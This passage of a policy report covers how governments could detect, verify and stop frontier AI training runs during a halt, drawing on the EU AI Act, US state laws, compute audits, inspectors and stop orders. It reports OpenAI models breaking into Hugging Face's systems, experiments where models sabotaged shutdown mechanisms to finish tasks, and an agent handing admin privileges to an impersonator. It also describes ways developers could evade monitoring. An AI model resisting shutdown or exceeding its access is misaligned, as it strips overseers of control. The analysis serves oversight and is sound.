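The European Union comes closest to requiring advance notice. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for "systemic risk", or after the developer learns that it will. The usual condition is training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the Commission discovers an unreported model that meets the condition, it can classify the model as having systemic risk itself.

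The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the compute before the main training run, since they have to allocate their chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have up to two weeks to notify the Commission. A developer that estimates a month ahead will notify before training starts, but one that estimates on the first day and takes the full two weeks will notify after the 100,000-chip cluster has performed 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly half the run.

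In the notice, the developer gives the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explains the method. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a run reported at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could use 1.04 × 10²⁶. Developers must count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data, but not the compute used to train a larger model from which the new one learns. The guidelines do not list the site, start date or number of chips among the notice's contents. Developers must also keep documents on their computing resources and energy use, but they only have to give these to the Commission on request.

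Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to enforce these duties. It can request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing an information request, wherever it is headquartered. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent those requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

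The EU AI Act amendments that entered into force on 27 July mainly give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that they did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also drops a formal step in the approval of codes of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply.

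The main gap in the Act for a halt is that it applies only to models placed on the EU market, so a company that trains a model just for its own use may not have to notify anyone. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. This reading is not binding, and the Court of Justice could reject it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, considers the status of internal use especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, since companies often use such systems internally.

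A July 2026 incident shows why internal models matter. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI later reported that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but in July the Commission could not yet fine anyone for reporting late.

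### Duties under American state laws

Federal law no longer requires developers to report large training runs, but three states have written their own rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the laws of California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law, the first state law to require independent audits.

| Law | Who reports | What | When | Does it cover a run in progress? |
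|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models for the EU market above 10²⁵ FLOP | Estimated FLOP and method; serious incidents | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold; incidents without undue delay | Yes, if the developer intends to market the model |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for the largest | Safety framework; critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Only if something goes wrong |
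| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Registration; safety framework; critical safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Only if something goes wrong |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Independent audits | Every year from 2028 | No, auditors usually arrive after a run has ended |

The state laws do not require developers to announce a training run before starting it. If training goes smoothly and the model gradually becomes dangerous, a developer may have no incident to report. If an incident does occur, the 100,000-chip cluster can perform 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than half the run, before a 15-day reporting deadline, but only 1.0 × 10²⁵ before a 72-hour one.

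California's summaries of internal risk are useful because they cover models that developers have not released. However, they contain the developer's own assessment of the danger, and the developer does not have to list the training runs or clusters behind it. New York's revenue test could exclude a well-funded laboratory that sells little, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would. The Illinois audits will help officials check whether earlier reports were honest and may discourage false ones, but yearly audits are far too infrequent to provide a list of current runs.

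### Identity checks and compute audits at cloud providers

If a developer doesn't report a run on rented chips, officials can learn about it from the cloud provider. The provider knows who pays for the chips, where they are and how long the customer has them. American export rules give officials little access to this information. Avellar and Grunewald note that as of July 2026 these rules did not directly regulate cloud access, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could set conditions on it when licensing chip exports. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS clearer powers.

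The first step is to establish who the customer is. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip exporters facing high-risk orders collect the buyer's legal name, registration number, owners, directors and intended use, then compare them with official lists of restricted companies. Cloud providers could make the same checks and also ask whether the customer's business explains its demand for computing. These checks work poorly against a well-organised evader, who can buy or create a company with a plausible line of business.

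The second step is to measure what the customer uses. In the audits that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the provider takes its billing records and usage logs and calculates:

FLOP = peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 8,000 H100s for 60 days and uses them at 40% of their peak speed:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 × 8,000 = 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The customer has passed the EU threshold. If the provider can't measure utilisation, it can assume a standard figure or estimate it from power use. If it assumed 20%, it would get 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and wrongly conclude that the customer was below the threshold. The provider also needs to know whether the customer used the faster 8-bit number format, because the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

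The same customer could instead rent 8,000 chips from each of four providers in turn, for 15 days at a time, and move the unfinished model from one to the next. Each provider would record only 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A ten-terabyte saved copy of the model would take less than 15 minutes to cross a 100-gigabit connection. The customer wouldn't need the newer methods for training across distant sites, because the whole run would be on one cluster at any time.

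Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share usage data, much as banks share signs of fraud. Cloud companies may not want to show their customer lists to competitors, so it might be easier for each to report chip-hours per customer to the authority, which would add up each customer's total. The reports should name the customer's ultimate owner, because otherwise four front companies would appear as four small customers. Foreign providers would have to take part too, or the customer could rent one of the four clusters abroad.

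Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits moderately effective and feasible within about a year. They propose reports twice a year, which may be enough to enforce a limit on total use, but six consecutive 29-day training runs could finish between reports. For a halt, providers should report any reservation large enough to reach the threshold as soon as the customer makes it. The authority would then know the customer's name, the site and the dates before training began, and could check them in the later audit. This would not cover developers that own their data centres.

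### Checking declared training

A developer determined to hide a run can also file a false report. An inspector can test a report by accounting for every chip-hour at the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which the operator records what its chips did, and the inspector confirms enough of those records to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

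To rule out a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster of 100,000 H100s over 30 days, the inspector has to account for more than 90% of the cluster's chip-hours. The cluster has 72 million chip-hours in that period, and at 40% utilisation the run would take 6.9 million of them, or 9.6%. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspector has to account for more than 99%.

Inspectors can check a record by repeating part of the work. The developer supplies a saved copy of the model, the next saved copy, and the data used to train the model between the two. The inspector trains the first copy on that data and checks whether the result matches the second. Repeating 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about three days on 10,000 H100s. The match is rarely exact, because small differences in how the chips calculate can change the result, so the inspector has to allow some margin.

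The rerun also exposes the model and its training data to theft. Rival states would need a data centre that both trusted to keep them secret, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A national regulator could more easily supervise the rerun on the developer's own chips.

Records of network traffic offer another check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash of the traffic, a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. The inspector would keep the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspector could pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where a rerun would show whether the declared work had produced it.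 If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks will find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the device would not directly prevent secret training. It is meant to keep the results from leaving the data centre unnoticed, which works only if inspectors make sure there are no other connections. A developer could therefore finish a forbidden model during a halt and keep it in the building, so officials would still need a way to see what the chips were doing.

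Neither technical check is ready for routine use. The traffic recorder is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Reruns between rival states still need the trusted data centre. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research and development.

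Whistleblowers can expose a false report without new technology. An engineer may know, for example, that a run reported at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used 2 × 10²⁶. Inspectors can also interview several employees separately about which runs occupied a cluster last month and compare their answers with the report. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective for many kinds of claim. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers.

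California's whistleblower protection covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who maintains the cluster would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report violations. An undeclared training run is not a violation if nobody has a duty to declare it. Making it an offence to omit or falsify a run report would therefore also protect more of the people who could expose undeclared or misreported runs.

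### What officials would know on the day of a trigger

Suppose the trigger had come in December 2026, halfway through a 29-day run in Texas. If the developer intended to sell the model in Europe and had followed the guidelines, the Commission would have the company's name and an estimate of the run's total FLOP. It might not have the address of the building where the run was taking place, and it would have no power to enter it. California might have the developer's safety framework and a summary of its internal risks, but New York's duties would not apply until January 2027.

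American enforcers would not find the location of the run, its progress or its saved copies in any of these documents. They would have to ask the company and trust its answer. That might work for the best-known developers, which are few and have reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Officials would be much less likely to hear about a run by a little-known laboratory or by a customer renting computing power through several companies.

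Legislators could close much of this gap within a year. California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and New York's will take about a year. The Commission has already published a method for counting FLOP, so a new law would mainly need to add the site, dates, number of chips and saved copies to the notice. Building enforcement takes longer. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties on these models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

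The reporting threshold must also be low enough before the halt is triggered. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without a new law, but the European Parliament and the member states then have at least three months to object. A developer could finish three 29-day runs in that time. A conditional treaty should therefore require short notices for smaller runs from the start, even if the halt would not cover them at first.

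The authority needs enough staff to read the reports and follow up on missing ones. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Mengesha warns that without continuous investment, live monitoring decays into periodic check-ins. The authority could test the system while no halt is in force by occasionally asking every registered developer for a current list of training runs and counting how many reply within a day.

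## Inspectors and monitoring equipment

Inspectors have to visit sites to check whether operators' reports are true. While a halt is dormant, they check that each cluster on the register exists and matches its entry. After the halt is triggered, they have to confirm that the machines have stopped and stay stopped, which takes many more people. Monitoring equipment can replace some inspectors, but the devices that work today are much better at detecting whether a machine has moved or is switched on than at detecting what it is computing.

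### How an inspection works

Avellar and Grunewald describe steps for checking exported chips, and an inspector enforcing a halt could follow nearly the same steps. Before the visit, the company sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, the logs that show when the chips arrived, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet the inspectors. Inspectors need these records first because they can't confirm that the right chips are present without knowing which chips should be there. Even without a list, they may notice a gross mismatch, such as a building too small for the chips its owner has bought.

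Inspectors may give notice of a visit or arrive unannounced, depending on the risk and the company's record. Either way, they need a right of entry, like the one BIS can require of foreign data centres in its validated end-user programme, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). At the gate, the inspectors check the company's representatives against the names they received in advance.

Inspectors pick chips at random and check their serial numbers against the inventory. The 2026 Super Micro indictment alleges that people involved in smuggling showed inspectors dummy equipment, so inspectors also have to check that the machines work and look for labels that someone has removed or replaced. They could test a server, for example, by having it run a short calculation whose answer and normal running time they already know.

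Inspectors photograph the equipment, recording the time and place in each image, and copy the matching inventory records. In their report, they list the chips they checked, any discrepancies and the company's explanation, and recommend what to do next. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS keep the reports in one database and use them when a licence comes up for renewal. A halt needs faster follow-up, with a search within days of any unexplained shortfall, because 1,000 missing H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

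Inspectors preparing for a halt should also find the backup generators, the breakers that cut power to the server halls, and every network cable that leaves the building. An official who arrives with a stop order will need to know these locations at once, though they matter little for export control.

### How many chips to check

At three minutes a chip, checking all of a 100,000-chip cluster would take 5,000 hours. A random sample is much quicker, and the earlier formula for false records also applies to missing chips. If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks find at least one gap with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Two pairs of inspectors could finish them in a day. The same 300 checks would detect a 1% loss about as well in a cluster of 100,000 chips as in one of 10,000, but 1% of the larger cluster is 1,000 chips. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance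 of detecting the loss of 100 chips from the larger cluster, which would take the two pairs more than nine days.

The formula assumes that chips go missing independently, but they are likely to go missing a whole server of eight at a time. Checking all eight chips in one server therefore reveals little more than checking one. Inspectors should check one chip in each of 300 servers.

Inspectors can look for undeclared machines by picking random positions on the floor plan, opening whatever is there and looking it up in the inventory. They will never find these machines by sampling from the owner's list.

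Even a perfect count does not show what happened in the weeks between visits. Quarterly visits, like quarterly reports, would miss most 29-day training runs, and inspectors busy reading serial numbers might not recognise a run in progress.

### Video checks and returned chips

Inspectors can do some checks remotely. Avellar and Grunewald describe fixed cameras, and walkthroughs in which an employee carries a camera wherever the inspector directs. They rate both as moderately effective, but less so than a physical visit, because an operator could stage the scene or replace the live video with AI-generated footage.

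Inspectors can make this harder by giving the operator unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack. A camera can also carry a cryptographic certificate showing that the pictures come from that device. If each camera is in view of another, tampering with one will appear on the other's recording. The specialised cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found an ordinary model with suitable certificates but could not confirm that it records the time and place in its footage.

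BIS could also choose a chip's serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip that had been smuggled abroad would probably not arrive in time. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, although no export authority uses it yet. They suggest that BIS lend the owner a spare chip while the original is away.

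The method is best at exposing large diversions. Ten requests will include at least one missing chip 98% of the time if an owner has diverted a third of its chips, but only about 10% of the time if 1% are missing. Returns would also be less useful for a halt than for export control, because an owner with a hidden cluster in the same country could fetch a requested chip from there.

### How many inspectors a halt would need

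The figures below are illustrative. They assume that each inspector works 200 days a year and that there are 300 sites, slightly below the low end of Pilz and Heim's range of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly visits by four people for three days | 300 × 4 × 4 × 3 ÷ 200 | 72 |
| Two resident inspectors at each site | 300 × 2 | 600 |
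| Two posts at each site, staffed round the clock | 300 × 2 × 5 | 3,000 |
| Every site switched off and sealed, with weekly one-day visits by two people | 300 × 52 × 2 ÷ 200 | 156 |
| 50 sites running with two round-the-clock posts, 250 switched off and sealed | 50 × 2 × 5 + 250 × 52 × 2 ÷ 200 | 630 |

While the halt is dormant, quarterly visits would be enough to keep the register accurate, and visiting 1,325 sites would take 318 inspectors. Guarding every site day and night after the trigger would take about 13,000 people, or about 40 times as many. Even that estimate is low, because a post needs cover for 8,760 hours a year and five inspectors who each work 200 eight-hour days supply only 8,000.

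Resident inspectors provide more coverage than visiting inspectors but less than monitoring equipment. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two at each commercial power plant. An inspector who works in a data centre every day will learn which halls are normally busy and which staff run the large jobs, and is more likely than a visitor to notice a change. But two residents cannot cover every night and weekend.

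Scher and colleagues also mention American slaughterhouses, which cannot legally operate unless government inspectors are present. A halt law could apply the same rule to permitted AI work, so that a shortage of inspectors would close sites instead of leaving them unwatched. Operators would then have a reason to want the government to hire more inspectors. MIRI's draft treaty contains a similar rule. If its technical body cannot establish that chips are not being used for forbidden work, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that they stay off.

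The size of the reserve therefore depends mainly on how much permitted work continues. If every site is switched off, seals and meters reduce the number of inspectors needed from 3,000 to about 150. In the last row of the table, guarding 50 running sites would take 500 people, almost four times as many as checking the 250 that are switched off. A government with few inspectors could begin by switching off most sites and reopen each one when it had the staff or equipment to monitor it.

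### Seals, cameras and meters

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, monitors over 700 declared facilities with the help of simple equipment. Scher and colleagues cite its count of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, an average of about two cameras and 33 seals per facility. The seals show whether anyone has opened a container or moved equipment. In a data centre, inspectors could put them on breakers, server cabinets and network connections.

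Power meters work particularly well at a site that is supposed to be off. By the estimate cited earlier, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 1,000 left running would draw about 1.3. That load would be obvious if everything else were off, but if the other 99,000 chips were answering customers' questions, it would be 1% of the total and could be hidden by ordinary fluctuations. The meter also has to be on the supply to the server halls, because a meter on the grid connection would miss power from the site's own generators.

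Ansari considers power metering ready to deploy now for rough detection of heavy computing. Metering alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study measures how often it would raise a false alarm.

Inspectors could also make training impractical by slowing the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Connections within a group would stay fast, but connections to the outside would carry only enough data for text to and from users, far less than chips need for the constant updates they exchange during ordinary training. A group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own. According to the paper, this should need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to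 stop anyone from adding cables. Training methods that combine results only occasionally would weaken the limit, so it would need regular testing against the newest of these methods.

| Equipment | What it can establish | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and fixed cameras | Whether anyone has moved or opened equipment | In use at nuclear sites; inspectors could install cameras in data centres at once |
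| Power meters | Whether a site or hall is running | In use |
| Laser scanners around a protected area | Whether anyone has crossed the boundary | In use in nuclear verification; new to data centres |
| Software that recognises training from power and network signals | What kind of work the chips are probably doing | Works with cooperative operators; unproven against evasion |
| Slower connections between groups of chips | That the groups are not training one model in the ordinary way | Existing parts, with some engineering still to do |
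| Secure processor attached to each chip | Whether the chip is doing its declared work | Design stage |
| Tamper-resistant meter inside each chip | How many operations it has performed | Research |

The secure processor has fallen furthest short of expectations. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected the most secure versions to take another two to five years. Fitting them to existing chips might then take one or two more years, provided officials already knew where the chips were.

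In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar view from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in training methods and military use of AI. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their proposed system needs special monitoring hardware in each data centre, and another data centre that all sides have checked and can trust with secret data.

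These estimates apply to a halt between rival states that lets other AI work continue. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A government could therefore begin enforcement with people, seals and switches while engineers finish the missing technology, but it would need more inspectors for every year the engineers took.

### Who could do the work now

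BIS has the most relevant experience of any American agency, because its officers already look for diverted chips. Its head, Kessler, told a House committee in July that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and should be "orders of magnitude larger" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The administration asked Congress to raise the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions to 669. Enforcement officials posted abroad would increase from 25 to 65.

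The 72 inspectors in the illustrative example would take up almost a quarter of the present 299 positions. If all 299 did nothing but guard data centres, they could fill two round-the-clock posts at each of 29 sites, and the enlarged unit could cover 66 sites. They also have other work. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), each agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads.

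Most of BIS's new staff would be criminal investigators. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more agents but only 38 specialised engineers, who would assess licence applications and serve as technical witnesses. Enforcing a halt requires people who can read a network plan and recognise a training run. BIS would also need a new law to inspect clusters in the United States that have nothing to do with exports.

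BIS's existing duties are growing too. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule on foreign data centres that sell remote access to advanced chips, as the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Exporters will need a licence if they know a data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule partly closes the gap in cloud regulation that Avellar and Grunewald described, but enforcing it requires checking what those data centres sell and to whom.

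The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested a total of $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, up from the $235 million Congress enacted for 2026, according to Torres Trade Law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, but it is only a committee bill. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full request would leave BIS short of resources.

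The public bodies that specialise in AI are less suited to this work. As Ansari notes, Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory mandate to do so. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is also a testing body. The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers, but they mainly concern documents and models. Even the staff of 160 that Pour Demain recommended for the office could guard only 16 sites round the clock. All three are better suited to judging whether a model has reached the trigger.

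Private auditors could take over much of the routine work. Avellar and Grunewald would let BIS accredit firms to review records, visit sites, direct video checks and write reports, but no such scheme exists yet. An auditor whom the data centre chooses and pays has a reason to overlook problems. The regulator could reduce that risk by assigning auditors at random and having its own staff repeat a tenth of the visits. In the illustrative example, the regulator would then need about seven full-time inspectors.

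Auditors would be less useful after the trigger, because an operator may then refuse to let them in. They could identify equipment and read meters, but a public official would have to accompany them to compel entry. If the law let the government call up accredited auditors in an emergency, they could still supply much of the technical skill that BIS lacks.

### Inspectors from rival states

The United States and China would each want its own people inside the other's data centres. In MIRI's draft treaty, an international technical body sets the standards for inspections, collects the results, and must pass everything it learns to both governments. Each government also runs its own verification effort, so neither has to rely on international officials.

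American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present before any training run above 10²² FLOP, and either could refuse written approval. They would check that the code used only permitted techniques, but could not take away data or storage devices. This would give each country strong assurance about the other's work, but also let it obstruct that work. For example, an inspector could delay a harmless medical model to slow a competitor. A conditional treaty could let foreign inspectors observe such runs before the halt is triggered and refuse approval only afterward.

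Under the draft, a state can request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site when it has credible information about forbidden work there. The host country must give access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. An operator could stop a training run and erase its records in that time, but would struggle to get 10,000 chips, which fill 1,250 ordinary servers, past inspectors at the gate.

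The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If a satellite search produced 5,000 suspicious buildings, as in the earlier example, foreign inspectors would need 250 years to visit them all. Domestic officials would have to clear nearly all of them, leaving challenge inspections for the few sites where the other side had good reason to doubt their findings.

A more serious weakness is that the treaty's executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. A halt treaty would be much stronger with that rule, or with a provision that treats a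 veto by the suspected state as a refusal to cooperate.

Military sites are even harder to inspect. A defence ministry may have thousands of chips doing secret work unrelated to AI training, and will not want a rival's engineers inspecting them. The MIRI draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. But much of the automated equipment is unfinished, and a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do so on a military base.

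The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a partial solution. Inspectors were stationed outside certain former missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Similar inspectors at a military data centre could detect deliveries of chips and measure the power supply without seeing the work done inside. They could confirm that a site was off, but if it kept running, they would have considerable doubt about what it was doing.

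The START I treaty required each side to share nearly all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment and information needed to interpret it. A halt treaty should require the same for power and network readings, because they are of little use to an inspector who doesn't know which sensors produced them.

Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities in the late 1980s and early 1990s and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency then began to assess each state using all the information it had, and from 1997 a new model agreement gave inspectors more access to look for undeclared material. Inspectors enforcing a halt will similarly need access to trade records, intelligence and tips from informants, and time to follow them up. If all 72 people in the example spend the year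 visiting declared sites, none will be free to investigate an undeclared one, such as a warehouse that has started drawing ten megawatts.

### Recruitment and training

BIS has grown slowly. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024, or about 17 a year. The bureau had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its staffing needs one budget at a time. The 2027 request would add 370 enforcement positions at once, twice as many as the whole bureau gained in those 11 years.

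The number of posts abroad has grown faster, from a very low base. The Heritage Foundation's undated paper *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* describes a single officer responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30. Kessler gave a figure of 25 a year later, so BIS appears to have added about 13, if both counts cover the same kind of post.

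New positions are expensive. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of 290 agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 each. Funding is also unreliable. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, 10.5% of BIS's budget, according to senators quoted in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Such cuts would probably worry inspectors who had just left secure jobs.

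Engineers are likely to be the hardest staff to hire. Someone who can tell a training run from ordinary inference on a large cluster can usually earn much more at the company under inspection than in government. Inspectors who visit sensitive sites will also need security clearance, which can take months. Governments could borrow engineers from national laboratories, or pay specialists for a few weeks of inspections a year, but would have to bar them from inspecting their own employers.

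If selecting an inspector took four months, clearance six and training another four, a government that started recruiting on the day of the trigger would wait 14 months for its first new inspector. Training has to cover electrical safety, chip identification, false labels and evidence handling, and some of it has to happen in working data centres.

A reserve would avoid most of this delay. After a short course, a police officer or soldier can watch a sealed breaker and read a meter at a dark site, while a few engineers move between sites to investigate anything unusual. Training 3,000 reservists for five days a year would take 15,000 working days, equal to 75 full-time staff, or about as much labour as the quarterly visits. Their training should include sending teams to real data centres at short notice, so that officials learn how many reservists turn up.

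Foreign inspectors need the longest preparation, because two governments have to accept each of them. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the United States and China test their verification procedures together before they agree on binding limits. The two governments could use those tests to approve a first list of inspectors, settle what equipment each team may bring and issue long-term visas. An inspector who waited six weeks for a visa after the trigger would arrive after the 29-day run had ended.

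## Stop orders, shutdown and penalties

Inspectors who reach a data centre on the day the halt is triggered need an order to serve. If the order is vague, the operator's lawyers will spend days arguing about what it covers, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs another 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each day. Governments should therefore draft the order while the halt is dormant, leaving blanks only for names, sites and times.

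### What the order has to settle

A stop order should list the known runs by site and register entry and also cover every other run above the threshold, so that a developer can't carry on under a new project name. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two MIRI researchers, would let an international agency pause "a training run or class of training runs". It would also ban post-training (further training of a model after its main run) that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for other training. An order that covered only main runs would not stop post-training.

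A stop order should let operators keep serving customers with models they have already released, but forbid any change to the weights of a covered model and any use of an unfinished one. It should cover use as well as weight changes because much of the computing in reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, looks like inference. The model produces huge numbers of answers, and a program adjusts the weights to favour the better ones.

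Saved copies are harder to deal with because a developer that keeps them can resume the run elsewhere, but deletion is hard to prove and would make a mistaken order very expensive. Halfway through the 29-day run, a saved copy represents about $70 million of computing at $2 per chip-hour. A better rule would let the operator save a final copy, encrypt it and leave it on site under seal, with the developer and the regulator each holding part of the key. All other copies would have to be deleted, and keeping one would be an offence. The draft treaty similarly requires states to hand over saved copies on request and bars a halted run from resuming without the agency's approval.

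The order also has to name the official who confirms that the work has stopped. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act tells companies whom to notify about a dangerous system but does not require anyone to confirm that it has stopped running. For a halt, the operator could send a signed statement and the meter readings within two hours, and an inspector could visit afterward.

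An operator who receives a stop order by telephone must be able to check that it is real. A hoaxer who stopped a 100,000-chip cluster for a day would waste $4.8 million of computing. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's. A code agreed in advance, or a call back to a number on file, would prevent most such hoaxes.

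Courts must be able to review the order without suspending it. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill introduced in July, offers a model. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a federal appeals court could then review the case. A judge might still suspend the order unless Congress limited that power too.

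Perez adds that each order should give its reasons, state the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless officials renew it. Expiry protects companies from forgotten or abusive orders, but during a halt it also lets training restart if an official misses a deadline. An order to a particular site could safely expire if the threshold ban stayed in force without needing renewal.

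Little of this exists in law. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. None of those requirements covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. The Kill Switch Act would not fill the gap, because the Secretary could act only after a defined incident.

### Four ways to stop the work

The times in this table are estimates for a site that officials have already located.

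| Method | Time to take effect | What else stops | Readiness | How outsiders can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator ends the job | Up to an hour | Nothing | Available now | Fall in power use; inspection of job records |
| Slower network between groups of chips | Hours at a prepared site, weeks elsewhere | Other computing that needs many connected chips | Existing parts, some engineering left | Inspection of cables; traffic meters |
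| Chips refuse to run without a new licence code | Up to the lifetime of the last code | All work on those chips | Low | Regulator's record of codes issued; fall in power use |
| Power off and seals on | Minutes after someone reaches the breakers | Everything on the same supply | Available now | Power meters, seals and visits |

Ending the training job is the natural first step, because the operator can save the model beforehand and leave everything else running. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly this could happen. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert about a model's behaviour have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and otherwise should pause the activity. But the operator can restart the job just as easily, so this method needs continuous metering or someone on site.

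Who carries out the command may also matter, because developers now use AI agents for much of their engineering. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. The experiments were artificial and show only that such behaviour is possible. Still, a person should end the job, using controls that no AI agent can change.

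Slowing the network makes it harder to restart training while inference continues. Suppose inspectors limit each group of 128 chips to an outside connection of one gigabit per second, and the groups are training a model whose weights take up one terabyte. Each exchange of updates is about as large as the weights:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours

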